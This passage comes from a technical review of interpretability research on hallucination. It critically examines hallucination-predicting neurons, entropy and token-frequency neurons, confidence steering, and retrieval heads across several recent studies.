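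Gemma-4-12B was the only model in that comparison that refused. Brzezinka steered it with a direction built from the difference between familiar and unfamiliar athletes. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals for well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering towards "familiar" lowered refusals for unfamiliar athletes from 73% to zero, and the model fluently invented biographies for them. The vectors added for these results were only about 39% and 13% as long as the residual stream, much shorter than the ones used on Gemma 2. They were still strong edits, since random directions of the same length turned the output into nonsense.

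Even this degree of control does not show what normally makes the model refuse. Among unfamiliar athletes, the natural familiarity score hardly predicted which ones Gemma would refuse to describe, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Gemma also refused more than half of the questions about real people but only 3% of those about cities, so its refusals must depend on something besides familiarity. Brzezinka notes that the edit acted at every token, including the answer tokens, and that showing the model naturally uses the signal would require a narrower intervention or evidence that the signal mediates refusal.

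Editing these models' representations of familiarity can therefore change whether they abstain or invent an answer, in some cases almost completely. There is only weak evidence that any single latent normally determines which they do, and the larger effects of whole directions suggest that many latents contribute. The obvious next experiment is to install and remove the natural values of many familiarity latents together, at several tokens. Che and Li ran such a test across several layers, but on latents for grammar rather than familiarity.

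## Neurons selected because they predict hallucination

Directions and SAE latents usually combine the activity of many neurons, but *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined individual neurons. It reported that fewer than one in a thousand of a model's MLP neurons, which it called hallucination-associated neurons or H-Neurons, are enough to predict whether an answer is false, and that turning them up or down changes the model's behaviour. Later experiments have mostly confirmed that such neurons predict errors, but editing them has had little effect on factual accuracy.

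### Measuring one neuron's contribution

Neuron j adds the vector zⱼwⱼ to the residual stream, where zⱼ is its activation and wⱼ its fixed output vector. Gao and colleagues divide the length of this vector by the length of the whole MLP block's output at the same token:

CETTⱼ = ‖zⱼwⱼ‖ / ‖z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + zₘwₘ‖

The paper describes the ratio as the fraction of the information at that token that comes from neuron j, but the neurons' ratios can add up to more than 1 because neurons can cancel each other out. For example, if one neuron adds (4, 0) and another adds (−3, 0), the block's output is (1, 0), and their CETT values are 4 and 3. The measure also ignores the sign of the activation.

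CETT stands for "cumulative errors of tail truncation" and comes from work on reducing the compute that models need. In *ReLU² Wins*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) applied the ratio to the combined output of a block's weakest neurons to measure how much the block's output would change without them. In LLaMA-2 7B, dropping the weakest 70% of neurons gave a CETT of 0.2 and lowered benchmark performance by only about 1%. Gao and colleagues apply the ratio to single neurons and treat it as a measure of causal influence. However, it measures only how much a neuron contributes to the block's output, and that contribution may not affect later layers.

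### Selecting neurons by sparse regression

To get clear examples, Gao and colleagues asked the model many TriviaQA questions and sampled ten responses to each. They kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly every time and 1,000 that it answered wrongly every time, never declining to answer. GPT-4o then marked the words that state the answer, such as "Sidney Lumet" in "The film was directed by Sidney Lumet".

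For each response, they averaged every neuron's CETT over the answer tokens and, separately, over the other tokens. They trained a logistic regression to distinguish the answer tokens of false responses (y = 1) from everything else (y = 0), so that it would not select neurons that are active in all answers or in all text. (One equation in the paper prints the labels the wrong way round.) With x for the list of averages and θ for the weights, the regression minimises

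loss = −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|, where p = σ(θ · x)

The last term, an L1 penalty, grows in proportion to the total size of the weights. It sets a neuron's weight to exactly zero unless the neuron improves the predictions enough to outweigh the added penalty. The neurons left with positive weights are the H-Neurons.

The strength of the penalty, λ, determines how many neurons remain. Gao and colleagues chose the value that maximised the sum of detection accuracy and TriviaQA performance with the selected neurons suppressed. If suppressing H-Neurons does little harm on trivia questions, this is partly because the selection favoured sets of neurons that could be suppressed without much harm.

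The timing of the measurements also weakens the causal argument. The model computes a neuron's activation at the token "Lumet" after writing "Lumet", so that activation cannot have helped choose the name. Activity at "Sidney" could have influenced "Lumet", but many trivia answers are only a token or two long. The selected neurons may therefore respond to a false answer instead of helping to produce it. Derogar Odolou and colleagues avoid this problem by reading neurons at the end of the prompt, so they also don't need a second model to find the answer.

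### Detection compared with random neurons

Gao and colleagues tested the classifier on new trivia questions, biomedical questions from BioASQ, and questions about things that do not exist. Each test contained equal numbers of hallucinated and faithful responses, so guessing would score 50%. For comparison, they trained classifiers on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives the classifiers' percentage accuracy, first with random neurons and then with H-Neurons.

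| Model | Trivia | Biomedical | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.0 / 76.9 | 56.0 / 71.0 | 56.9 / 71.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.7 / 78.4 | 59.4 / 75.5 | 80.9 / 91.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.1 / 70.1 | 52.9 / 66.0 | 50.6 / 43.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.2 / 83.6 | 61.8 / 72.0 | 58.2 / 95.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.4 / 82.7 | 66.9 / 74.3 | 69.6 / 96.7 |

Classifiers using H-Neurons did better than those using random neurons in every case but one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the H-Neuron classifier was right only 43.1% of the time on invented entities, which is worse than guessing, although the paper's text says that H-Neurons did better in every setting. The scores above 90% on invented entities may be easier to achieve than they look. A faithful response about something that doesn't exist has to reject the question or admit ignorance, so the classifier only has to tell an abstention from a confident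 answer.

The classifier used about nine of Llama-3.1-8B's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons (0.02 per thousand). Nine neurons chosen because they predict hallucination should predict it better than nine chosen at random. Derogar Odolou and colleagues found that selection helps mainly with very small sets, so Gao and colleagues ran their comparison where selection has the largest advantage.

Classifiers trained on instruction-tuned models also predicted errors in the corresponding base models, and instruction tuning changed the H-Neurons' weights relatively little. Gao and colleagues conclude that these neurons emerge during pretraining, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that training rewards guessing. These results are good evidence that the predictive signal is present before instruction tuning, but they do not show that the base models' errors depend on these neurons.

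### Scaling the neurons changes compliance

To test what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor α between 0 and 3 while the model wrote. A factor of 0 silences a neuron, 1 leaves it alone and 3 triples its activation. They measured four kinds of behaviour:

- answering a question with a false premise, such as one about the feathers of cats
- giving the answer found in a document that contains made-up information
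- abandoning a correct answer after the user says "I don't think that's right"
- complying with harmful requests

All four rates generally rose with α, by an average of about 3.0 percentage points per unit of α in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. Some curves were uneven, and in Gemma-3-4B the tendency to abandon correct answers rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues conclude that H-Neurons encode over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. On this view, hallucination is one result of over-compliance, because the model supplies an answer when the user expects one.

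Over-compliance and factual error are different. A model can comply with a harmful request without saying anything false. A model that abandons a correct answer under pressure had that answer available, unlike one that never learned it. Only the false-premise test comes close to measuring ordinary factual hallucination.

The test with the misleading document suggests that turning the neurons down could even increase contextual hallucinations in a system that answers from supplied documents. The models were instructed to answer from the document, so an answer that followed it was faithful to it. Turning the neurons down made the models less likely to give that answer.

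Gao and colleagues also did not report scaling random neurons as a control, though they compared H-Neurons with random neurons for detection. We therefore can't tell how much of the change in compliance is specific to H-Neurons.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, ran the missing test of whether scaling these neurons' activations changes the error rate. They selected neurons separately for six subject areas, and neurons selected for one area transferred poorly to the others. They then scaled the neurons' activations in three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Silencing the neurons raised the error rate by 0.0019, or about two extra errors per thousand questions (p = 0.316). Tripling their activations lowered it by 0.0006. Scaling random neurons, as a control, changed it by about zero.

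This is limited evidence against a causal role in factual errors, because most of the tasks asked for a label or a choice, such as whether a piece of code was vulnerable, and Vaddi and Vaddi counted every wrong label as a hallucination. Only the trivia questions resemble the ones Gao and colleagues used to select the neurons. The edits may also have missed neurons that do cause errors, because an L1 penalty does not reliably select every neuron that carries a signal.

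### Why the regression picks one of two similar neurons

Suppose neurons A and B respond to the same thing, and B's CETT is always 5% higher than A's. When A's value is 1, B's is 1.05, and their weighted values must add up to 2 for the regression to make good predictions. Any weights that satisfy θ_A + 1.05 θ_B = 2 give the same predictions, so only the penalty determines which weights are chosen.

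| Weights (A, B) | L1 penalty: sum of sizes | L2 penalty: sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| A alone (2, 0) | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| B alone (0, 1.905) | 1.91 | 3.63 |
| Both (0.951, 0.999) | 1.95 | 1.90 |

The L1 penalty is lowest when all the weight is on B, so the regression selects B and drops A, though A is just as informative. If A's values happened to be slightly higher than B's in another sample of questions, the regression would select A and drop B. The L2 penalty, another common choice, is lowest when the two neurons have almost equal weights.

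None of this depends on which neuron affects the answer. If later layers use only A, silencing B changes nothing, even though B is in the published list. If later layers add A and B, silencing B removes about half of the effect.

Che and Li call it association when a neuron predicts a behaviour, and control when editing the neuron changes that behaviour. Neither property makes a neuron uniquely responsible, which would require that the behaviour depends on it and that no other neuron would do the same job. When later layers add the outputs of neurons A and B, both neurons predict the behaviour and editing either one changes it, but neither is uniquely responsible.

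Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, distinguished the information that individual neurons encode from the information the model uses. They also criticised the common practice of using the same probe to rank neurons and to evaluate the ranking, since a good score may reflect a good probe rather than a good ranking.

### Five checks on the selected neurons

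Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They selected two to ten neurons at a time out of 348,160. The neurons predicted errors well on biomedical questions (AUROCs of 0.974 and 0.955), less well on trivia (0.811 and 0.735), and poorly on NQ-Open, a set of questions from web searches (0.628 and 0.612).

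Cavus and colleagues say their detection gaps on the first two datasets exceeded those Gao and colleagues reported. But the two sets of gaps can't be compared directly, because Cavus and colleagues calculated AUROC minus 0.5, while Gao and colleagues calculated the difference in accuracy between H-Neurons and random neurons.

They then applied five checks, the first three to Gemma alone:

| Check | Result |
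|---|---|
| Does a selected neuron have a close correlate outside the set (correlation above 0.7)? | 19 of 22 did |
| Does the method select the same neurons from resampled data? | Average overlap of 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Does an L2 penalty rank the same neurons highest? | 0% to 25% of them |
| Do edits to the selected neurons do more than edits to random ones in the same layers? | Small differences |
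| Does the method select the same neurons on other datasets and models? | Up to 4 in common; none on all three datasets |

The overlap in the second check is the number of neurons that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. For trivia it was 0.47, which means that two sets of ten neurons would share six or seven. Vaddi and Vaddi found a similar average, 0.467, when they changed only the random seed. The selection is far from arbitrary, because two random sets would almost never share a neuron, but the method that produced a published list of H-Neurons could also have produced different lists.

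We would expect the 19 close correlates if the regression were picking representatives from groups of similar neurons. But with 348,000 candidates, most neurons may have a close correlate, so the count would be more informative if compared with the same count for randomly chosen neurons. The disagreement between the L1 and L2 penalties is stronger evidence because it directly matches the two-neuron example.

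A few neurons did recur. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 appeared in the trivia and biomedical sets for Gemma and again in the biomedical set for MedGemma. Cavus and colleagues suggest silencing it alone as a follow-up, but they did not do so. It may be only the most convenient representative of its group.

### Silencing the neurons lowered accuracy

For the fourth check, Cavus and colleagues multiplied the selected neurons' activations by 0 or 2 and measured each model's accuracy on 500 questions over five random seeds.

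| Model and questions | Silenced | Unedited | Doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, trivia | 0.472 | 0.496 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma, biomedical | 0.477 | 0.486 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

They take these results as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect, because silencing them changed accuracy significantly in both models (p < 0.001 and p = 0.026). But accuracy fell, meaning the models gave fewer correct answers. If the neurons caused hallucination, silencing them should have turned some false answers into correct ones, which would raise accuracy, or into abstentions, which would leave it unchanged.

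Silencing H-Neurons might have lowered accuracy by making the model abstain more often. If these neurons push a model to answer, silencing them could make it decline questions it would have got right, and the scoring counted explicit refusals as incorrect. Counting false answers and abstentions separately would have tested this. The other likely explanation is general damage to the model, which Cavus and colleagues acknowledge they did not rule out. Doubling the neurons' activations also lowered accuracy in both models, as we would expect if any disturbance did some harm.

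The significance test doesn't show that the selected neurons are special either, because Cavus and colleagues used it to compare silencing them with making no edit, not with editing random neurons. It was a McNemar test, which checks whether significantly more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Of 500 trivia questions, Gemma got about 12 fewer right when the selected neurons were silenced and about 7 fewer when random neurons were edited, so the difference specific to the selected neurons is about 5 answers. In MedGemma, editing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, a larger change than the 0.9-point drop from silencing the selected ones. For future work, Cavus and colleagues propose a stricter control that edits neurons closely correlated with the selected ones.

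### Medical questions

*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared selected and random neurons more directly. It tested three medical models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on about 21,000 questions from four medical question sets. At the best layer, a linear probe predicted wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.86.

Selecting neurons helped only when the probe used fewer than about 50. By about 300, random sets did as well as selected ones, and 500 random neurons did better than the whole layer. When Vankadaru and colleagues selected neurons with an L1 penalty, they kept between 1,619 and 3,806, or 15% to 27% of a single layer. Gao and colleagues selected only about nine in the whole of Llama-3.1-8B. The number depends on the strength of the penalty, so a short list of neurons does not show that the signal is confined to a few neurons.

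Some of the probe's success may come from differences between datasets rather than from detecting individual errors. The models' error rates varied widely between datasets. Meditron-7B was wrong on 74% of the questions in one set of medical exam questions and on 5% of those in an automatically generated set. A detector given only the dataset each question came from could therefore do well on the combined data. The last column below gives the AUROC of such a detector, calculated from the published counts.

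| Model | Best probe | 500 random neurons | Dataset alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.72 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.67 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, recognising the dataset would account for almost the whole score, since their probes scored only 0.58 to 0.61 when tested separately on each of two sets of exam questions. The Llama probe clearly does more than recognise the dataset, because it scored 0.79 and 0.86 on the same sets. Dataset recognition could also help explain why random neurons work so well, as the style of a question probably affects neurons throughout a layer.

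Vankadaru and colleagues then steered the neurons with the highest CETT on held-out questions. The output changed by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The difference was 0.0042, with a 95% interval from −0.0002 to 0.0096. They also compared targeted steering with the controls in each of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, and found no significant differences after correcting for the number of tests.

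The interval barely includes zero, so the selected neurons may have a slightly larger effect than random ones. But even the upper limit is below 0.01, too small to be very useful in practice. Stronger steering did not make correct answers reliably more or less likely.

The 16 tests are less informative than the combined estimate because some included very few errors. The researchers steered on a fifth of the data, which on the automatically generated questions left about 45 wrong answers each for BioMistral and Meditron and about 18 for Llama. Vankadaru and colleagues describe such comparisons as underpowered, meaning they would probably miss a real effect. The researchers also made all the edits at a single layer, and their controls (random neurons, unrelated directions and a steering strength of zero) could not show that an edit there could correct an answer.

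### Invented citations

The best evidence that suppressing selected neurons can reduce errors comes from a study of model-written academic references. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct list papers on computer-science topics from memory, then checked each title, author list, year, venue and DOI (a paper's permanent identifier) against a database and the web.

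Their selection method partly addresses the problem of correlated neurons. They used an elastic net, which combines the L1 and L2 penalties. In the two-neuron example, their mixture would penalize keeping both neurons by 1.75 and keeping B alone by 1.89, so it would keep both. They also repeated the selection on 20 random halves of the data and kept only neurons chosen more than 60% of the time. This left 30 to 224 neurons for each field, out of 1.77 million.

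The table compares the percentage of correct entries in each field when the experimenters edited that field's own neurons, silenced random neurons, or made no edit.

| Field | Unedited | Silenced | Multiplied by 4 | Random silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 82.8 | 4.7 | 59.9 |
| Authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| Year | 48.5 | 46.5 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Venue | 41.2 | 35.1 | 31.6 | 35.2 |
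| DOI | 54.6 | 55.2 | 38.1 | 49.1 |

Silencing the neurons improved titles and author lists by more than six points each, as we would expect if these neurons contribute to errors. Abstention can't explain the gain, because the required format did not allow the model to decline. The collapse at four times the normal activation is weaker evidence, since such a large edit could damage recall in many ways. Chen and colleagues also did not report amplifying random neurons for comparison.

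The gains are also uncertain. Accuracy fell for years and venues, and the average over the five fields rose by only about one point. Each condition covered about 100 references, so a gain of six points is about six references, and the sampling error on each of those two unedited figures is about four points. Silencing the selected neurons gave better results than silencing random ones in four of the five fields (p = 0.062). But silencing random neurons cut title accuracy by 16 points, an oddly large effect for such a small part of the model. That drop makes the selected neurons look better by comparison.

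The edited model also wrote new lists of papers, so its titles may have been more accurate because it cited better-known work. Asking the original and edited models for the authors and year of the same named papers would rule out this explanation.

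## Neurons that set the model's confidence

Researchers picked the H-Neurons because they predict errors, and then struggled to show what those neurons do. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) instead uses a model's weights to find last-layer neurons that write to unusual directions, then traces how they change the output. Some of them clearly affect how confident the model is in its next token, but they rarely change which token it ranks highest.

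Confidence here means how concentrated the model's probabilities are. The usual measure is entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the model spreads probability over more tokens.

### How an entropy neuron works

Before computing logits, the model normalises the residual stream by dividing it by a measure of its size. (GPT-2 first subtracts the stream's average.) Stolfo and colleagues found that the unembedding matrix, which turns the normalised stream into logits, maps about a dozen of the 768 directions in GPT-2 Small's stream to almost zero. The neurons they studied, called entropy neurons, write almost entirely into those directions. This barely changes the logits directly, but it increases the stream's size, so the normalisation divides everything by a larger number.

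Suppose the stream has only two numbers and the output layer uses only the first. The stream (12, 9) has length 15, so dividing by the length makes the first number 12/15, or 0.8. If an entropy neuron adds 7 to the second number, the stream becomes (12, 16), with length 20, and the first number after division falls to 12/20, or 0.6. The logits shrink by a quarter, although the neuron changed only the second number.

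Smaller logits give flatter probabilities. The model turns logits ℓ into probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σ exp(ℓⱼ). Here is the effect of halving three logits:

| Logits | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.52 |
| 2, 1, 0.5 | 0.63, 0.23, 0.14 | 0.91 |

The first token is still the most likely, because dividing every logit by the same positive number can't change their order. (Some models add fixed biases after the division, which makes this only approximately true.)

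Training could favour such a neuron because it penalises a model by −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Halving the logits raises this loss from 0.17 to 0.46 if the first token is correct, and lowers it from 3.17 to 1.96 if the third is correct. Halving them therefore lowers the average loss if the third token is correct more than about one time in five and the first is correct the rest of the time.

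### Direct effects and effects through normalisation

To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues ablated one neuron at a time by setting its activation to its average. Let x be the unedited stream, x′ the edited one, s(x) the number by which the model divides the stream, and L the loss computed from the normalised stream. Leaving out the subtraction of the average, the two effects are

total effect = average of |L(x′/s(x′)) − L(x/s(x))|

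direct effect = average of |L(x′/s(x)) − L(x/s(x))|

The direct effect is measured with the divisor fixed at its value from the unedited run, so the neuron can act only through the logits it writes to. In the two-number example, removing the neuron takes the stream from (12, 16) back to (12, 9). The first number rises from 0.6 to 0.8 if the divisor changes too, but stays at 0.6 if the divisor is fixed at 20, so the direct effect is zero and the whole effect passes through normalisation.

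On 25,600 tokens of web text, 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small had total and direct effects of about the same size. For six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total. The share that passed through normalisation, calculated as 1 − direct/total, was about 80% in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B. In those two families, "entropy neuron" describes less than half of what the neurons do. The shares are also approximate, since the two routes can partly cancel. (Normalisation can also make up for part of an ablation elsewhere in the model.)

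Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) confirmed the mechanism in a different way in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced the changing divisor in GPT-2 with a constant and briefly retrained the model to adapt. Ablating the three strongest entropy neurons raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version with a constant divisor.

That version was also overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. The paper prints 0.019 as 0.0019, which lies outside the interval it reports, 0.018 to 0.020. The disabled neurons may explain some of the overconfidence, but Baroni and colleagues suspect other causes because removing normalisation affects every layer.

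### A hedging neuron in GPT-2

Neuron 11.2378 (neuron 2,378 in layer 11, the last layer) is one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small. When Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its average, the model's loss fell slightly on tokens it had predicted correctly and rose sharply on some it had got wrong with high confidence. In one passage, the model wrongly predicted "otherapy" after the fragment "Mes". The neuron was active there and limited the loss by lowering the model's confidence, but it did not change the prediction.

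The neuron is especially active on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens so that GPT-2 could predict the second copy from the first. (The main text reports 100 such inputs and the appendix 500.) The model's loss and entropy both fell on the second copy. When the researchers fixed neuron 11.2378 at its average activation from the first copy, entropy on the second copy fell by up to 70% more. So the neuron normally keeps the model from becoming too certain that the repetition will continue.

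They also found that induction heads help activate the neuron. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed. Forcing one of them to attend only to the first token of the input greatly reduced the neuron's activity, and doing the same to two more brought its activity close to the level on the first copy.

This is better causal evidence than most detection studies offer. The edits replaced a neuron's value with its own average rather than an extreme value, and they show that GPT-2 uses the neuron to regulate confidence. But the experiments tested next-token prediction on web text, and Stolfo and colleagues leave question answering to future work.

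### Token-frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. A model with no information about the next token does best to predict each token at its overall frequency, so shifting the output towards those frequencies is another way to express uncertainty. To test how much of a neuron's effect comes from this shift, they ablated the neuron and then restored the logits' component along the frequency direction. For the five neurons they selected in Pythia-410M, this removed much of the ablation's effect on the loss.

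One of them, neuron 23.417, moves the model's output towards the overall token frequencies and raises its entropy. It does this by making common tokens less likely, which works because Pythia on average predicts them more often than they occur. As with the entropy neuron, ablating this neuron lowered the loss on tokens that the model had predicted correctly.

Unlike a change of scale, a shift towards common tokens can change which token comes first. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found a single direction in the unembedding matrix that approximately encodes token frequencies, in models with 0.4 to 405 billion parameters. They treat a frequency neuron as one of many components that can write to this direction. If λ is the strength of the final state along it, the model's prediction is approximately

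p(token) ∝ frequency(token)^λ × evidence from the context

The experimenters multiplied λ by 0.65 while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved 1,536 school maths problems. Without the edit, the model solved 87.7% of them. The edit reduced its errors by 14.3%, or about 27 out of 189, while equally large changes along a random direction only made the model worse. In one problem, the unedited model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and didn't count the host of the party. With the edit, it wrote the less common word "invited" after "friends", counted the host and reached the right answer.

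In this case the frequency signal helped cause the error. The evidence for a general effect is weaker. In a wider test, all nine models improved at their best setting, but picking the best of several settings makes some improvement likely by chance, and only two of the gains were statistically significant. Liu and colleagues suggest using λ to detect hallucinations but did not test this use.

### Causing confidence and causing error

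Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model's logits are 4 for "Sydney", 2 for "Canberra" and 1 for "Melbourne". An entropy neuron that halves these logits lowers the probability of "Sydney" from 84% to 63%. If the model always writes its most likely token, it answers "Sydney" in both cases. "Sydney" was already the top answer before the neuron acted, so the cause lies earlier in the computation. The neuron also can't affect later words, because no later layer uses its output and the chosen token is the same.

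The neuron can still determine whether a detector catches the error. A detector that flags answers below 70% probability would catch "Sydney" when the neuron is active but miss it when the neuron is ablated. Ablation would then make hallucinations look more confident without creating new ones. Even when the neuron works normally, low entropy is an imperfect sign of a correct answer, partly because trained refusals also have low entropy (*Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, 2026).

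A neuron that sets the model's confidence can also change its answer if the model samples answers at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots often do. Halving the logits then raises the chance of an answer other than "Sydney" from 16% to 37%. This helps here because the other answers include the right one. If "Canberra" had been the top answer, the same neuron would have caused errors.

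Real entropy neurons may also affect content directly. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested the 5% of directions that the unembedding matrix amplifies least, in ten models of up to 8 billion parameters. With the normalisation scale held fixed, changes along these directions moved the logits less than random changes of the same length, but changed the predicted probabilities several times as much on average. The directions carry much of the difference between the model's two leading candidates, such as "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the". A neuron that writes to these directions could therefore change which candidate the model picks when the two are about equally likely.

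Xu did not test entropy neurons, and Stolfo and colleagues used a narrower set of directions, about 1% of the total in most models. The same region also seems to carry information about errors, since *HARP* (2025) builds a hallucination detector from the lowest 5% of directions. Nobody seems to have checked whether that detector partly measures the output of entropy neurons.

### Tests on factual answers and newer models

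Very little work tests these neurons on factual errors. There seems to be no published experiment that ablates entropy or token-frequency neurons in a recent model and counts false answers and abstentions separately.

The closest study is *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025), which gave five models prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of" and recorded whether each model copied the false statement, answered from memory or did neither. Replacing the entropy neurons' activations with their averages changed this outcome on only 0.1% to 1.0% of prompts. In three models, including Llama-3-8B, replacing the entropy neurons' activations changed more outcomes than doing the same to at least 98% of random sets of neurons, so the effect is probably real but tiny. The models always wrote their most likely token, which pure rescaling cannot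 change, so the few changes probably came from the neurons' direct effects on the logits.

The effect depended heavily on the replacement value. In Llama-3-8B, replacing the activations with their averages changed the outcome on 0.5% of prompts, while setting them all to about three standard deviations above average changed it on 99.5%. Each neuron may sometimes reach such a high value, but they are unlikely to all reach it together. An edit that changes almost every answer may also have broken the model's output.

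Entropy neurons also don't obviously explain why instruction-tuned models differ in confidence from their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* found largely the same entropy neurons in both, with similar weights. The tuned model could still activate these neurons more or less strongly.

### Stated confidence and the decision to answer

Researchers have made more progress with larger components and whole directions. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had two 3-billion-parameter models answer a question and then, in a second step, rate their confidence from 0 to 99. They edited ten attention heads and MLP blocks only during the second step, so the edits could change the confidence rating but not the answer. In Llama-3.2-3B, the calibration error fell from 0.570 to 0.018 when they replaced these components' outputs with averages from runs in which the correct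 answer had been substituted.

Ratings can have a low calibration error without separating right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 20% of the time and always states 20% confidence has no calibration error. A gentler steering edit left a larger calibration error (0.063) than the replacement edit but a better Brier score (0.146 against 0.161). The Brier score is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. The replacement edit therefore probably made the ratings less informative about individual answers.

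Confidence matters most for hallucination when the model can decline to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B on 500 multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. They steered the model along the difference between its average states on high-confidence and low-confidence answers, using vectors at most 6% as long as the residual stream vector.

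| Steering | Abstained | Accuracy when it answered | Correct answers | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest towards low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% | about 99 | about 68 |
| Strongest towards high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% | about 250 | about 215 |

The last two columns follow from the published percentages. The model's accuracy on the questions it answered fell only slightly, but the number of false answers more than tripled because it stopped abstaining. Editing a model's confidence can therefore cause many more hallucinations even if it has little effect on which answer the model chooses.

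It is less clear that the direction represents confidence in the ordinary sense. Kumaran and colleagues chose the examples by how much more probability the model gave its best answer than the option to abstain, so the direction may partly encode the choice to abstain. Their mediation analysis attributes 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but it counts the probability of the abstention option as part of that shift. Since the model abstains when that option is the most likely, the analysis is nearly circular. An experiment on GPT-4o gives better evidence that models use confidence. The model's confidence, measured before it had the option to abstain, predicted its later abstentions much better than question difficulty did. This is only an association, because the experimenters could not edit GPT-4o's internal states.

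## Retrieval and copying heads in answers drawn from a document

Confidence neurons mostly affect how sure a model is of an answer that earlier components have selected. When the answer is in a document in the prompt, some of those components are attention heads that copy text from the document. Removing these heads makes models hallucinate, which is some of the clearest causal evidence in this field. This evidence explains how models answer correctly, but the errors they make with these heads intact may have other causes.

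### The retrieval score

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) called these components retrieval heads and found them with a "needle in a haystack" test. The experimenter hides a short sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text and asks a question that only the needle answers. In one example, the question asks for the best activity in San Francisco, and the needle is a recommendation to have a sandwich in Dolores Park.

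As the model writes its answer, a head earns credit for a token if two conditions hold:

1. The token is part of the needle.
2. The head gives its largest attention weight to that same token inside the needle.

The head's retrieval score is then

score = needle tokens the head earns credit for / all tokens in the needle

Suppose the needle is "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park", with each word as one token, and the model repeats it correctly.

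| Word the model writes | Where the head attends most | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| eat | "eat" in the needle | yes |
| a | first token of the prompt | no |
| sandwich | "sandwich" in the needle | yes |
| in | first token of the prompt | no |
| Dolores | "Dolores" in the needle | yes |
| Park | "Dolores" in the needle | no |

This head scores 3/6, or 0.5. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests, which combined three needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and ten needle positions in the text. They called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. In four families of open models, 3% to 6% of heads were retrieval heads, and about half or more scored zero. Fine-tuned models had largely the same retrieval heads as their base models.

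### What models write without these heads

Wu and colleagues tested whether models need these heads by masking them, which means setting their outputs to zero. When they masked the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50% on new needle tests. Masking random heads lowered scores much less.

The masked models still wrote fluently. Their answers about San Francisco included going to the beach or visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. When only some of the heads were masked, the answer mentioned the sandwich but not the park, which suggests that the remaining heads partly compensated.

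*Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) repeated the test on newer models. The needle was a random five-character passphrase placed in the text of old books, so no model could have memorised it.

| Model | Heads masked | Unedited | Retrieval heads masked | Random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 87 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

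The difference from random heads is very clear, but the scoring may exaggerate the damage. An answer counted as correct only if all five characters were right, so a model with a 50% chance of copying each character correctly would score about 0.03.

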